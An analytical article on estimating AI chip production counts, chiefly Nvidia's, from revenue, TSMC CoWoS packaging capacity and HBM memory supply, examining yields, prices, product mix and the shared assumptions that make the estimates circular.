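SEMI VISION's newsletter also divided expected 2025 demand for CoWoS wafers among customers: Nvidia 63 per cent, Broadcom 13, AMD 8, Marvell 8, and Amazon with its design partner Alchip 3. Some of these wafers are used for networking chips rather than AI chips, and only part of Broadcom's share is for Google's TPUs.

Analysts can't learn much about these shares from equipment orders, because the same machine can package chips for several customers. They can instead ask people in the supply chain, or work backwards from the number of chips they expect each designer to sell. They often publish figures without saying which method they used.

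DIGITIMES openly relies on industry contacts. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, cited "supply chain sources" for the statement that Nvidia and Apple dominated TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging. SemiAnalysis's 2023 report on CoWoS and memory mentions "channel checks", meaning conversations with suppliers and customers, but it does so when discussing memory makers. SemiAnalysis sells its estimates for each CoWoS customer to subscribers. Industry contacts may know about real orders, but outsiders cannot tell whether two analysts spoke to the same people.

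Banks appear to reason at least partly from demand. In August 2026 Morgan Stanley predicted that AMD would use more CoWoS capacity in 2027 and that Nvidia's share would fall. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that the bank based this on growing demand for processors that run AI agents. If so, AMD's wafer count would become a less reliable guide to how many AI chips it makes. Morgan Stanley may also have checked with suppliers. JP Morgan publishes estimates of each customer's wafers, which Epoch AI uses to check its own, but Epoch AI notes that the bank's method is not public. SEMI VISION published its capacity shares without explaining how it derived them.

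A packaging count can be circular if the number of wafers was itself worked out from expected chip sales. Suppose a bank expects Nvidia to sell 5 million Blackwells. At 16 packages per wafer and a 90 per cent yield, it would calculate that Nvidia needs about 347,000 wafers. An analyst who starts from that number of wafers and makes the same assumptions will get 5 million chips again and learn nothing about production. An analyst who assumes a 98 per cent yield will get 5.4 million, solely because of the different yield.

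Epoch AI's own shares have this problem because it calculates wafer numbers from its estimates of chip sales, which it bases mostly on revenue. Its figure for Nvidia, about 59 per cent of CoWoS capacity in 2025, is useful for studying bottlenecks, but a packaging count that used it would largely repeat the revenue count.

### How many packages fit on a wafer

TSMC attaches logic dies and memory to interposers that are still part of a 300-millimetre wafer. It then cuts the wafer into packages and mounts each on a base called a substrate, as SemiAnalysis explains. The number of packages per wafer therefore depends on the size of the interposer.

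To estimate that size, Epoch AI lays out the logic dies and the memory stacks, each about 11 by 11 millimetres. It then works out how many interposers fit on a wafer, leaving out a strip around the edge. The examples below follow the same steps, assuming a 3-millimetre strip (Epoch AI's figure for logic wafers) and adding 2 millimetres to each interposer's length and width for gaps and margins.

The H100 has an 814-square-millimetre logic die and six memory positions, according to Patel and colleagues. The standard version uses five positions for memory and fills the sixth with blank silicon of the same size. Lithography machines print dies of up to 26 by 33 millimetres, so the logic die could measure about 26 by 31. With three memory positions on each side, the parts would cover 48 by 33 millimetres, and the interposer would be 50 by 35, or 1,750 square millimetres.

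The wafer's usable area is about 67,900 square millimetres, enough for 38 of these interposers if none of it were wasted. But rectangles leave gaps around the edge of a circle, so a straight grid fits only 28, in eight rows of 1, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 and 1.

Blackwell's package is much larger than the H100's. The B200 has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI, and eight memory stacks. If the dies sit one above the other, with four stacks on each side, the interposer measures about 55 by 54 millimetres. A wafer then fits 16 interposers in a grid with rows of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 2, the same number as in Nvidia's keynote video. A Blackwell package therefore needs 1.75 times as much of a CoWoS wafer as an H100.

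Small errors in interposer dimensions can have a large effect on the count. If the Blackwell interposer were 2 millimetres longer on each side, its area would grow by 7 per cent, but 14 would fit on a wafer instead of 16. The Blackwell figure can be checked against Nvidia's video. For chips without such a video, Epoch AI relies on estimates from public specifications, analysts and press reports.

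### CoWoS-S, CoWoS-L and their yields

CoWoS-S uses one continuous piece of silicon as the interposer. Patel and colleagues gave its thickness as 100 microns, about that of a sheet of paper, and warned that bigger interposers risked cracking during assembly. SemiAnalysis later gave this risk as the reason for using CoWoS-L in Blackwell.

In CoWoS-L, the interposer is mostly organic material containing layers of wiring, with small silicon bridges where the connections have to be densest. For *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), TechInsights took apart a B200 from a Supermicro server and confirmed the design, finding two dies close to the maximum printable size, eight memory stacks from SK Hynix and an interposer with bridges.

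Early Blackwell yields with the new process were low until a change to one of the chip's masks, the templates for printing its circuits, fixed the main fault by late 2024. Epoch AI assumes that yields improved during 2025 but stayed below the 95 to 99 per cent that it uses for CoWoS-S. Its separate B200 cost estimate allows for yields from 65 to 95 per cent. The same number of wafers would produce 46 per cent more chips at the top of that range than at the bottom.

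More recent evidence favours the higher end. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported this figure after TSMC's technology forum in Hsinchu in May 2026. If 98 per cent applies to CoWoS-L, yield is now one of the smaller uncertainties for Blackwell, though applying that figure to wafers from the difficult early months would still be a mistake.

### A count from wafers to chips

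The table shows an example count for Nvidia in the fourth quarter of 2025, assuming that every Nvidia wafer is used for Blackwell. The capacity is a linear interpolation between year-end figures, Nvidia's share comes from SEMI VISION, and the packages per wafer come from Nvidia's video. The utilisation and yield of 90 per cent are illustrative. The last column changes one input at a time across a range taken from the estimates above.

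| Input | Value | Running result | Range tried | Final count, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for the quarter | 198,000 wafers | 198,000 wafers | 184,000–212,000 | 1.50–1.73 |
| Utilisation | 90% | 178,000 wafers | 60–100% | 1.08–1.80 |
| Nvidia's share | 63% | 112,000 wafers | 59–70% | 1.51–1.80 |
| Packages per wafer | 16 | 1.80 million packages | 14–16 | 1.41–1.62 |
| Packaging yield | 90% | 1.62 million chips | 65–98% | 1.17–1.76 |

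Because the inputs multiply, raising or lowering any one of them by 10 per cent changes the count by 10 per cent, to 1.78 million or 1.46 million. If all five were 10 per cent too high, the count would be 61 per cent too high. Utilisation and yield cannot exceed 100 per cent, so if an analyst assumes that both are nearly perfect, any error in those two inputs will make the count too high.

The capacity row leaves out some of the calculation behind it. Raising the figure for the end of 2025 by 10 per cent, from 70,000 to 77,000 wafers a month, would raise fourth-quarter capacity by 9 per cent but full-year capacity by only 6.5 per cent, because the 2024 starting point would stay the same.

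The count also depends on which chips Nvidia made. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia was still adding H200s to its stock in late 2025, which use the smaller Hopper package. If TSMC had used a tenth of Nvidia's wafers for Hopper, with 28 packages per wafer and a 97 per cent yield, the total would have been about 1.76 million chips, or 9 per cent more.

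## What does a count based on memory supply assume?

Memory makers disclose more about HBM than TSMC does about CoWoS. SK Hynix and Micron have both published figures that let outsiders estimate their HBM revenue. To turn that revenue into a chip count, an analyst also needs to know how much memory the companies sold and which chip designers received it.

### Stacks, wafers and dollars

A count can start from the HBM stacks that suppliers shipped, the memory wafers they started, or the value of their sales. Each requires a different calculation of M, the gigabytes available to one designer. In the table, s is the designer's share of the supply.

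| Starting point | Calculation of M | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| S stacks shipped | S × q × s | q, gigabytes per stack |
| B wafers started | B × g × z × s | g, gigabytes per wafer if every die worked; z, memory yield |
| V dollars of sales | V × s / c | c, price per gigabyte |

The last step is the division introduced earlier, N = M × y / m, where y is the packaging yield and m is the memory in one chip.

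Memory supply is easiest to convert into chips when it is counted in stacks. If Nvidia received 8 million stacks and the packaging yield was 90 per cent, it could make 900,000 Blackwells, which have eight stacks each. The calculation doesn't require the capacity of a stack, which is 24 gigabytes in a B200 and 36 in a B300. The result still depends on the chip generation. According to the think tank IFP, the H100 has five stacks and the H200 six, so the same 8 million would make 1.44 million H100s or 1.2 million H200s. However, suppliers rarely say how many stacks they ship.

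Wafer estimates are easier to find but harder to convert. HBM is a kind of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and suppliers make it on the same production lines as other DRAM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) put HBM at 18 per cent of DRAM wafers at the end of 2025 but only 8 per cent of DRAM output in bits. A wafer used for HBM therefore produced roughly 40 per cent as much memory as a wafer used for other DRAM. The same publication's forecast for 2027 implies about 35 per cent.

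TrendForce gave a lower figure in Seoul in November 2026. According to Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, TrendForce said that HBM needs three to four times as many wafers for the same output, so each wafer yields 25 to 33 per cent as much. An analyst who used 25 per cent instead of 35 would count 29 per cent fewer chips from the same wafers.

Stacking causes some of the loss, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer had a 99 per cent chance of surviving, 92 per cent of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 89 per cent of twelve-layer ones. Suppose a wafer holds 500 memory dies of 3 gigabytes each, and 60 per cent of them end up in working stacks. That leaves 900 gigabytes, enough for about 2.8 B300s at a packaging yield of 90 per cent.

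Chip counts based on wafers are also sensitive to assumptions about timing. In its report on Huawei, Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, and treats analysts' wafer figures as year-end rates rather than averages for the year. Together, these assumptions cut one of its estimates for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

### The size of the HBM market

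For 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI starts from dollars. It estimates each quarter's sales from one supplier at a time:

global HBM market = supplier's HBM revenue / supplier's market share

SK Hynix said HBM made up about 30 per cent of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40 per cent in the fourth, so a reader can calculate its HBM revenue from its accounts. Micron said its HBM revenue exceeded $1 billion in the second quarter of its 2025 financial year and reached nearly $2 billion in the fourth.

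The market shares come from the research firm Counterpoint, and small differences in them change the estimated market total. If Micron earned $2 billion and had 20 per cent of the market, the total would be $10 billion. At 22 per cent, it would be $9.1 billion. Counterpoint needed an estimate of the whole market to calculate Micron's share. If it used about the same revenue for Micron as Epoch AI does, dividing that revenue by the share only recovers Counterpoint's estimate.

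Epoch AI uses whichever supplier's figures are most informative in a given quarter, then checks the results against annual totals. Micron put the whole market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Micron knows its own sales but has to estimate its competitors'. Epoch AI's quarterly figures rise from $2.5 billion in early 2024 to $11.2 billion in late 2025, with a dip in between. Epoch AI is less confident in these figures than in the annual totals.

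The market total also depends on which months the analyst includes. When Epoch AI moved the period back eight weeks, as it had for CoWoS, the total fell from $35 billion to $31.6 billion.

### From $35 billion to Nvidia's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used $24.3 billion of HBM in 2025, or 69 per cent of the market. Converting that figure into a chip count requires a memory price and a product mix. The example below uses $15 per gigabyte, near the middle of the $14 to $17 range in Epoch AI's B200 cost estimate. It assumes that 20 per cent of the chips were H200s with 141 GB each, 40 per cent were B200s with 192 GB, and 40 per cent were B300s with 288 GB. The product mix and the packaging yield are illustrative.

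| Step | Figure used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the HBM market | Micron's total | $35 billion |
| Keep Nvidia's share | 69.3 per cent | $24.3 billion |
| Divide by the memory price | $15 per gigabyte | 1.62 billion gigabytes |
| Remove memory lost in packaging | 90 per cent yield | 1.46 billion gigabytes |
| Divide by memory per chip | 220 gigabytes | 6.6 million chips |

A price of $14 per gigabyte gives 7.1 million chips, and $17 gives 5.8 million. *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (Moon, 2026) gives a price of roughly $1.50 per gigabit for Samsung's HBM3E, the type of memory in Blackwell. At eight gigabits to the gigabyte, that is about $12 per gigabyte, which would raise the count to 8.3 million. A memory count that starts from dollars is therefore as sensitive to errors in the memory price as a revenue count is to errors in the chip price.

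The product mix matters about as much. With 40 per cent H200s and the rest split equally between the two Blackwells, the average chip has 200 gigabytes of memory and the count is 7.3 million. With 10 per cent H200s and 60 per cent B300s, the average is 245 gigabytes and the count is 6.0 million. Combining these mixes with prices of $14 to $17 gives counts from 5.3 million to 7.8 million chips.

Nvidia's accounts are not enough to determine the mix of chip models. Epoch AI estimated when the H200 replaced the H100, which has only 80 gigabytes of memory, by fitting a curve to six public data points.

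### Where Nvidia's share comes from

Nobody outside the industry observed Nvidia receiving 69 per cent of the world's HBM. Epoch AI calculated the share, like Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity, from its estimate of Nvidia's chip sales, with additions for unsold stock. It multiplied those chips by their memory and the price per gigabyte, then allowed for packaging losses. If U is the number of chips it started with, then, leaving aside memory still in storage:

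s = (U × m × c) / (y × V)

An analyst who puts this share into the dollar-based formula gets:

N = (V × s × y) / (c × m) = U

Everything except U cancels out. The analyst could double the memory price or halve the size of the market in both equations and still get the same number of chips. A memory count that uses this share is therefore the revenue count plus unsold stock. The example above gives a range of answers only because it changes the price and mix without recalculating the share. Epoch AI acknowledges this dependence, writing of its chip sales estimates that "any error there propagates downstream".

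The size of the market is still useful as a ceiling, because designers cannot use more memory than was made. Epoch AI gives a chance of around 5 per cent that the four large designers' estimated use of HBM in 2025 exceeds the supply. If its central estimate that they used about 90 per cent of the supply is right, the four could have made at most 11 per cent more chips than estimated, unless they drew on older stocks or their chips contained less memory than assumed.

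Even the ceiling depends on the memory price. If the 90 per cent is based on $15 per gigabyte, the same chips would need about 102 per cent of the market at $17, which is impossible, and only 72 per cent at $12. At a low price, there could be enough memory for many chips that the revenue count had missed.

For 2026, Epoch AI's report on Huawei works in the other direction, starting from SemiAnalysis's estimates of memory wafers. It assumes that Nvidia will use 52 per cent of the world's HBM and arrives at about 5.9 million Nvidia chips. The count depends heavily on that share. Each percentage point adds roughly 113,000 chips, and keeping the 69 per cent from 2025 would have given 7.8 million. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 52 per cent is a share of output and the 69 per cent is a share of spending.

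This method would also be circular if a company's share of memory came from forecasts of chip shipments. TrendForce expects Nvidia to account for 42 per cent of HBM demand in 2027 and Google for 31 per cent, up from 22 per cent. Sean links Google's increase to its TPUs, which suggests that TrendForce bases these shares at least partly on the number of chips it expects each company to make.

Memory makers' delivery records would avoid the problem. In October, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영* that SK Hynix had agreed volumes and prices for 2027 with its main customers. Suppliers therefore know the shares that outsiders are trying to infer.

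### Memory bought and chips made

The example's 6.6 million chips are more than the 4.5 million that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2025. Much of the difference is stock, which consists of the roughly 700,000 unsold H200s, plus Blackwells that were finished or still in production. Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of the unfinished chips already contained HBM, with a range of 55 to 82 per cent, while its earlier analysis assumed half.

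Some of the memory was not in chips. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 per cent of Nvidia's $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026 to AI chips, and assumes that 30 to 70 per cent of that part was HBM. The midpoints give about $1.4 billion of HBM, enough for roughly 300,000 B300s at $15 per gigabyte and a 90 per cent packaging yield. The full ranges give 170,000 to 440,000 B300s.

Google and Amazon are harder to adjust for because their manufacturing partners hold the stock. Epoch AI does not model their inventories and thinks it probably underestimates their HBM use as a result.

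Stockpiling can distort a quarter even more. In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers' estimated use left 36 per cent of the HBM market, or about $2.65 billion, unexplained. Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks in December alone. Epoch AI values these at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, assuming 16 gigabytes per stack and $12 to $15 per gigabyte. The unexplained share fell to 15 per cent in the next quarter. An analyst who assumed that all the memory sold in late 2024 went into chips made in late 2024 would have counted some chips that did not yet exist, including Huawei chips made later from stockpiled memory.

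Long-term contracts are even less closely tied to production. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October 2026, mainly because of multi-year memory purchases, according to Sean. These commitments are weak evidence of how many chips Nvidia made in that quarter.

### Prices after 2025

A memory price of $15 per gigabyte is already out of date for new contracts. HBM4, the next generation, costs more than HBM3E, and a general DRAM shortage has strengthened the suppliers' position. Prices also differ between customers. In August 2026 the investment bank Cantor reported SK Hynix's HBM4 prices, based on what people in the memory industry had told it at a trade show. 박 (2026) relayed the report in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*. The table converts these and other reported prices to dollars per gigabyte.

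| Memory | Price per gigabyte | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung HBM3E, 2026 | about $12 | Moon |
| Average for all HBM, 2026 | $13.40 | Sean, from TrendForce |
| HBM4, 2026 | at least $16.40 | Sean, from TrendForce |
| Average for all HBM, 2027 | $29.60 | Sean, from TrendForce |
| HBM4, 2027 | $24–44 | Sean, from TrendForce |
| SK Hynix HBM4 for Nvidia | $32 | 박, from Cantor |
| SK Hynix HBM4 for Broadcom | $36 | 박, from Cantor |
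| SK Hynix HBM4 for AMD | $40 | 박, from Cantor |

If Cantor's contacts were right, Nvidia gets 25 per cent more memory per dollar than AMD. An analyst who applied Broadcom's price to Nvidia's spending would undercount Nvidia's chips by 11 per cent.

Forecasts of HBM prices have changed quickly. In October 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected HBM contract prices to fall in 2026. By December, demand for ordinary server memory had risen so much that TrendForce (2025) saw room for HBM3E prices to increase. *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) then reported analysts' forecasts for 2026 of rises of 8 per cent at Samsung, 1 per cent at SK Hynix and 22 per cent at Micron. Suppliers usually set HBM prices once a year, so the big increase comes in 2027.

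TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecast that HBM shipments, measured in bits, would grow by 50 to 60 per cent in 2027. Together with the 122 per cent rise in the average price, that would make the market 3.3 to 3.6 times as large in dollars. An analyst who divided 2027 sales by the 2026 price would count more than twice as many chips as the memory could support.

### Changes in memory per chip

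Memory per chip is also becoming less predictable. In June 2026, TrendForce expected Rubin Ultra, an Nvidia chip planned for 2027, to have 384 gigabytes. By August, Nvidia was considering stacks with eight layers instead of twelve. If the number of stacks and the memory dies stayed the same, that would reduce the total to 256 gigabytes, which Epoch AI uses as its median. Epoch AI also mentions reports of versions with as little as 192 gigabytes.

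The same amount of memory would be enough for 50 per cent more chips at 256 gigabytes each than at 384. The same spending on memory would cover fewer extra chips, because every stack needs a base die, and a shorter stack spreads the die's cost over less memory. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reported TrendForce's estimate that eight-layer stacks would cost 10 to 20 per cent more per gigabyte. At those prices, the same spending would cover 25 to 36 per cent more chips.

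TrendForce described higher shipments as a secondary aim for Nvidia, behind faster memory, but Cantor's contacts said Nvidia preferred eight-layer stacks because it wanted to keep shipments at about 15 million GPUs despite the shortage. If so, Nvidia is adjusting the memory in each chip to reach a target number of chips. An analyst who still assumed 384 gigabytes per chip when the chips had 256 would undercount the chips by a third.

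## Which assumptions do the three counts share?

Every count depends on an assumed product mix, because a company spreads its revenue, CoWoS wafers and memory over several chip models. An error in the mix therefore biases all three counts in the same direction. Packaging yield affects the packaging and memory counts, and it also affects a revenue count if the analyst estimated the chip's price from its manufacturing cost. The price of HBM affects that kind of revenue count and any memory count that starts from a dollar figure. Other inputs, such as the capacity of TSMC's packaging lines, affect only one count, so an error in them would make the counts differ.

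### How far each input moves each count

The elasticity of a count is its percentage change when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. In N = R / P, for example, raising the price by 1 per cent lowers the count by about 1 per cent, so the elasticity is −1. The table has two columns for the revenue count, one for reported prices, which Epoch AI mostly uses for Nvidia, and one for prices calculated from cost, which it uses for Google's TPUs. The memory count in the table starts from an amount in dollars.

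| Input | Revenue count, reported price | Revenue count, price from cost | Packaging count | Memory count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 0 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Packaging yield | 0 | +0.8 to +0.9 | +1 | +1 |
| Die size | 0 | −0.2 to −0.3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Selling price | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| HBM price | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| Memory per chip | 0 | −0.6 | 0 to −0.3 | −1 |
| Share of the larger chip in the mix | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
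| Manufacturing lag | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Most of the figures in the cost column come from each component's share of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025, the four large US designers spent 63 per cent of their chip component costs on memory, 15 per cent on packaging, 13 per cent on logic dies and 10 per cent on everything else. If the seller's margin is fixed, the price rises in proportion to the cost, so a 1 per cent rise in the HBM price adds about 0.6 per cent to the price of the chip. Memory's share was 52 per cent in early 2024, so revenue counts of this kind have become more sensitive to the HBM price. These shares are averages, so the elasticities for any single chip will differ somewhat.

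Memory per chip affects the packaging count only through the number of memory stacks, because additional stacks need a larger interposer and taller ones don't.

The figure for the lag assumes that output grows by 20 per cent a quarter. With a longer lag, the chips sold in a given quarter must have entered packaging earlier, when there was less capacity. Epoch AI uses eight weeks for both packaging and memory, but its range for memory extends to 16 weeks. If the memory lag were 16 weeks, a memory count that used eight would be about 12 per cent too high, but the packaging count would not change. The two lags are related because memory has to arrive before packaging starts, but a company may have bought the memory long before then.

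### Yields and die size

A failed package wastes both its space on the CoWoS wafer and its memory, so the packaging and memory counts both depend on the packaging yield. If an analyst assumes a yield of 90 per cent and the real figure is 75 per cent, both counts will be 20 per cent too high, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

Something similar could have happened with early Blackwells. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 2U Air-Cooled MGX GB200 NVL2 Still Suffers From “Thermal Issues”* cited a Morgan Stanley note saying that Nvidia discovered the low yields only after packaging. Nvidia then scrapped the faulty units, wasting the CoWoS capacity and HBM3E used to make them. If the real yield was 65 per cent, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the B200, an analyst who assumed 90 per cent would have overcounted by 38 per cent, whether counting from packaging capacity or memory supply. A revenue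 count based on reported prices would have avoided the error, because Nvidia earned nothing from the scrapped packages.

Die yield matters much less than discussions of chipmaking might suggest. Manufacturers test dies before packaging them, so a low yield means the designer needs more logic wafers, but it doesn't reduce the number of packages as long as there are enough wafers. In 2023 there were plenty. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia had ordered H100 wafers well before it needed them, and TSMC was storing them, almost finished, until it had the capacity to package them. A lower die yield would have used up that store faster without changing the number of H100s.

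Logic wafers have since become scarcer. According to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times its capacity. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use that process. If a designer runs out of working dies, its packaging slots go unused and its memory piles up. An analyst who assumes that packaging lines are full and that all the memory went into chips would overcount chips with both the packaging and memory methods. Die yield can therefore cause a shared error even though neither formula includes it.

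Die yield also affects a price calculated from cost, but only weakly. If an analyst assumed a die yield of 60 per cent for the B200 and the real yield were 40 per cent, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the logic dies would cost 50 per cent more than the analyst had calculated. Logic is about 13 per cent of a typical chip's cost, so the calculated price would be about 6.5 per cent too low and the revenue count about 6.5 per cent too high.

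Die size affects the packaging count because larger dies need a larger interposer. Based on the dimensions estimated earlier, Blackwell's two dies cover a little over half of the interposer, so making them 1 per cent larger adds about 0.5 per cent to its area. This lowers the packaging count by about 0.5 per cent on average, though the number of packages per wafer changes in steps.

When the price comes from a cost model, a larger die also raises the cost of logic, because fewer dies fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random and 60 per cent of dies work, making the die 1 per cent larger raises its cost by about 1.5 per cent. That adds only about 0.2 per cent to the cost of the whole chip, plus a little for the larger interposer.

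### Selling prices and memory prices

An error in the selling price affects only the revenue count, so comparing it with a physical count can expose the error. The price of the H200 varies widely between buyers. IFP cites industry sources who said that some customers could pay as little as $17,000 to $19,000, compared with a reported $27,000 in China and $30,000 to $34,000 on online markets. At $26,000 each, revenue of $26 billion corresponds to a million H200s. If the real average were $18,000, Nvidia would have sold 1.44 million. Packaging and memory counts based on good supply data would show the higher number, and the 44 per cent gap would be large enough to reveal the error.

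That check fails if the analyst calculated Nvidia's share of wafers or memory from its revenue, as Epoch AI did. The same price error would then affect all three counts.

An error in the HBM price is harder to detect than one in the selling price because it can affect two counts. Suppose an analyst raises the assumed price from $15 to $17 per gigabyte without changing the total spent on HBM. The memory count falls by 12 per cent. For Google's v7, which has 192 gigabytes, the higher price also adds $384 to a manufacturing cost of about $5,000, so the revenue count falls by about 7 per cent. Because both counts fall, comparing only those two would hide most of the error. The packaging count would not change, and neither would a memory count that started from the number of stacks.

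The link is much weaker for Nvidia, because the HBM price affects only the premium for the GB300's extra memory. At $17 per gigabyte, that premium would be $6,800 instead of $6,000, a difference of less than 2 per cent of the chip's price.

### The H200 and the B300

The product mix can cause an error that is much harder to notice. In the example below, a company sells only H200s and B300s. The prices are close to the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for 2025. The numbers of packages per wafer come from the earlier layouts, with the H200 using the same layout as the H100.

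| | H200 | B300 | B300 relative to H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $26,000 | $43,000 | 1.65 times |
| Packages per CoWoS wafer | 28 | 16 | 1.75 times the wafer space |
| Memory | 141 GB | 288 GB | 2.04 times |

Suppose the company sells a million chips, 60 per cent of them B300s. With no packaging losses, it earns $36.2 billion and uses about 51,800 wafers and 229 million gigabytes of memory. An analyst who knows all three totals exactly, but not the mix of chips, would get the following counts.

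| Assumed B300 share of units | Revenue count | Packaging count | Memory count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,164,000 | 1,184,000 | 1,238,000 |
| 60% (correct) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 70% | 955,000 | 951,000 | 940,000 |
| 90% | 877,000 | 866,000 | 839,000 |

Raising the assumed share from 60 to 70 per cent lowers the revenue, packaging and memory counts by 4.5, 4.9 and 6.0 per cent respectively. All three are now too low, but the highest is only 1.6 per cent above the lowest, and few analysts would investigate a gap that small. The packaging result depends slightly on the layout. With 29 H200s or 15 B300s per wafer, the packaging count would fall by 5.6 per cent instead of 4.9.

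The error is hard to see because the B300 costs more, takes up more of the wafer and contains more memory, all by broadly similar proportions. If those proportions were identical, comparing the counts would reveal nothing about the mix, however accurate the totals were.

Other pairs of chips are easier to tell apart by comparing the counts. The B200 and B300 use the same amount of CoWoS wafer, but the B300 has 50 per cent more memory. If the analyst raised the B300's assumed share of Blackwells from 60 to 70 per cent, the revenue count would fall by 1.5 per cent and the memory count by 3.7 per cent, while the packaging count would stay the same. The H20 takes about as much wafer space as an H200 but sold for less than half the price. If a tenth of the chips the analyst counted as H200s were H20s, the revenue count would be 5.6 per cent too low and the packaging count would be correct.

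Much of the public evidence about Nvidia's mix of chips comes from its executives' statements about revenue, so even analysts who start from wafers or memory probably have to use them. Converting revenue shares into unit shares requires prices, so a price error can slightly affect the physical counts too. For example, suppose the B300 earned two-thirds of Blackwell revenue and the B200, at $37,000 each, earned the rest. The B300 would have made up 63 per cent of Blackwell units if it sold for $43,000, or 60 per cent if it sold for $49,000.

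The evidence about revenue can also be inconsistent. When Epoch AI divided up Nvidia's sales, it attributed about $126 billion to Hopper outside China, while Huang announced $100 billion. Huang may have rounded the figure, and some of the difference may be revenue from servers or other chips. Epoch AI also says it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper. An analyst who used the same division to estimate the chip mix for all three counts would repeat any such error in each.

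### Four kinds of dependence

Counts can depend on each other in four ways. Analysts can use the same quantity, such as packaging yield or product mix, in more than one count. They can also take different inputs from the same source, use one estimate to calculate another, or adjust several estimates to match the same published total.

TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sees CoWoS Order Surge* (2025) relayed a newspaper report that Nvidia had secured more than 70 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS-L capacity for 2025 and would ship more than 2 million chips. An analyst could use the capacity share in a packaging count, then compare the result with the shipment figure. But a match might only mean that the newspaper's sources had a consistent picture of Nvidia's orders. If that picture was too optimistic, both figures would be too high.

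One organisation's estimate can also be based on another's. IFP estimated how many H200s Nvidia could export to China by starting from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold. It assumed that about half were H200s and that 75 per cent of those went to the United States, which gave an export ceiling of about 787,500. Any error in Epoch AI's total would carry over into that ceiling, so the two figures are not independent evidence for the number of Hoppers.

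An estimate of Nvidia's production can depend on memory prices and packaging yields even when the revenue count behind it uses only reported prices, because it also has to include unsold chips. Epoch AI estimates their number by dividing the value of Nvidia's inventory by the manufacturing cost of each chip. It values the 700,000 unsold H200s at $3,480 each, or about $2.45 billion, and assumes that most of the remaining finished AI chips are Blackwells. At its estimated cost of $6,400 per B200, $1 billion of inventory is about 156,000 chips. If HBM cost $17 per gigabyte instead of $15, it would be about 145,000.

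A shared input can also make the counts diverge. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity to estimate the cost of packaging a B200. If the estimate of that share were 10 per cent too high, a packaging count would also be 10 per cent too high. The estimated packaging cost would rise by about $110, so a revenue count that used a cost-based price would be nearly 2 per cent too low. This divergence would make the error easier to spot.

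Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes checking the chip-sales model by comparing component use with outside estimates of supply. This check is useful only if those estimates were not based on chip sales.

When an analyst adjusts an estimate to match a published total, the match provides no further support for that total. For example, in January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, based largely on evidence about Amazon's data centres. A month later Amazon disclosed a total of 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure. Comparing the original estimate with Amazon's total tested the data-centre method, and the estimate was about 80 per cent too high. The revised estimate matches the total because Epoch AI took it from Amazon's disclosure.

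Two methods can also agree because both were fitted to the same figure. If one analyst adjusted the assumed Hopper price until a revenue count reached Huang's 4 million, and another adjusted the assumed packaging yield until a packaging count matched it, their counts would agree even if the price and the yield were both wrong. They could still test the methods by applying them to a later period without adjusting them again.

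### Nvidia and Google

Nvidia's prices are partly observed, and a revenue-based count of its chips can be checked against Huang's totals. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million Blackwells up to October 2025, about 15 per cent below the 3 million packages implied by Huang's figure. Google publishes no such total for TPUs, and TPU prices come from a cost model.

Suppose analysts assume a packaging yield of 97 per cent for TPUs, the middle of Epoch AI's range for CoWoS-S, when the real yield is 90 per cent. The packaging and memory counts would each be about 8 per cent too high. The cost model would also underestimate how much memory and logic Broadcom loses in failed packages, so the estimated price would be too low and the revenue count 6 to 7 per cent too high. The three counts would therefore differ by 2 per cent or less, even though all were too high. For an Nvidia chip, a revenue count based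 on reported prices would be unaffected, so the other two counts would exceed it by about 8 per cent.

Errors in a cost model can also occur together. A shortage can raise the prices of memory, packaging and logic wafers at once, and a new manufacturing process can have low yields at several stages. In its earlier analysis of component supply, Epoch AI drew each uncertain input independently, so the simulation would have produced such combinations only by chance.

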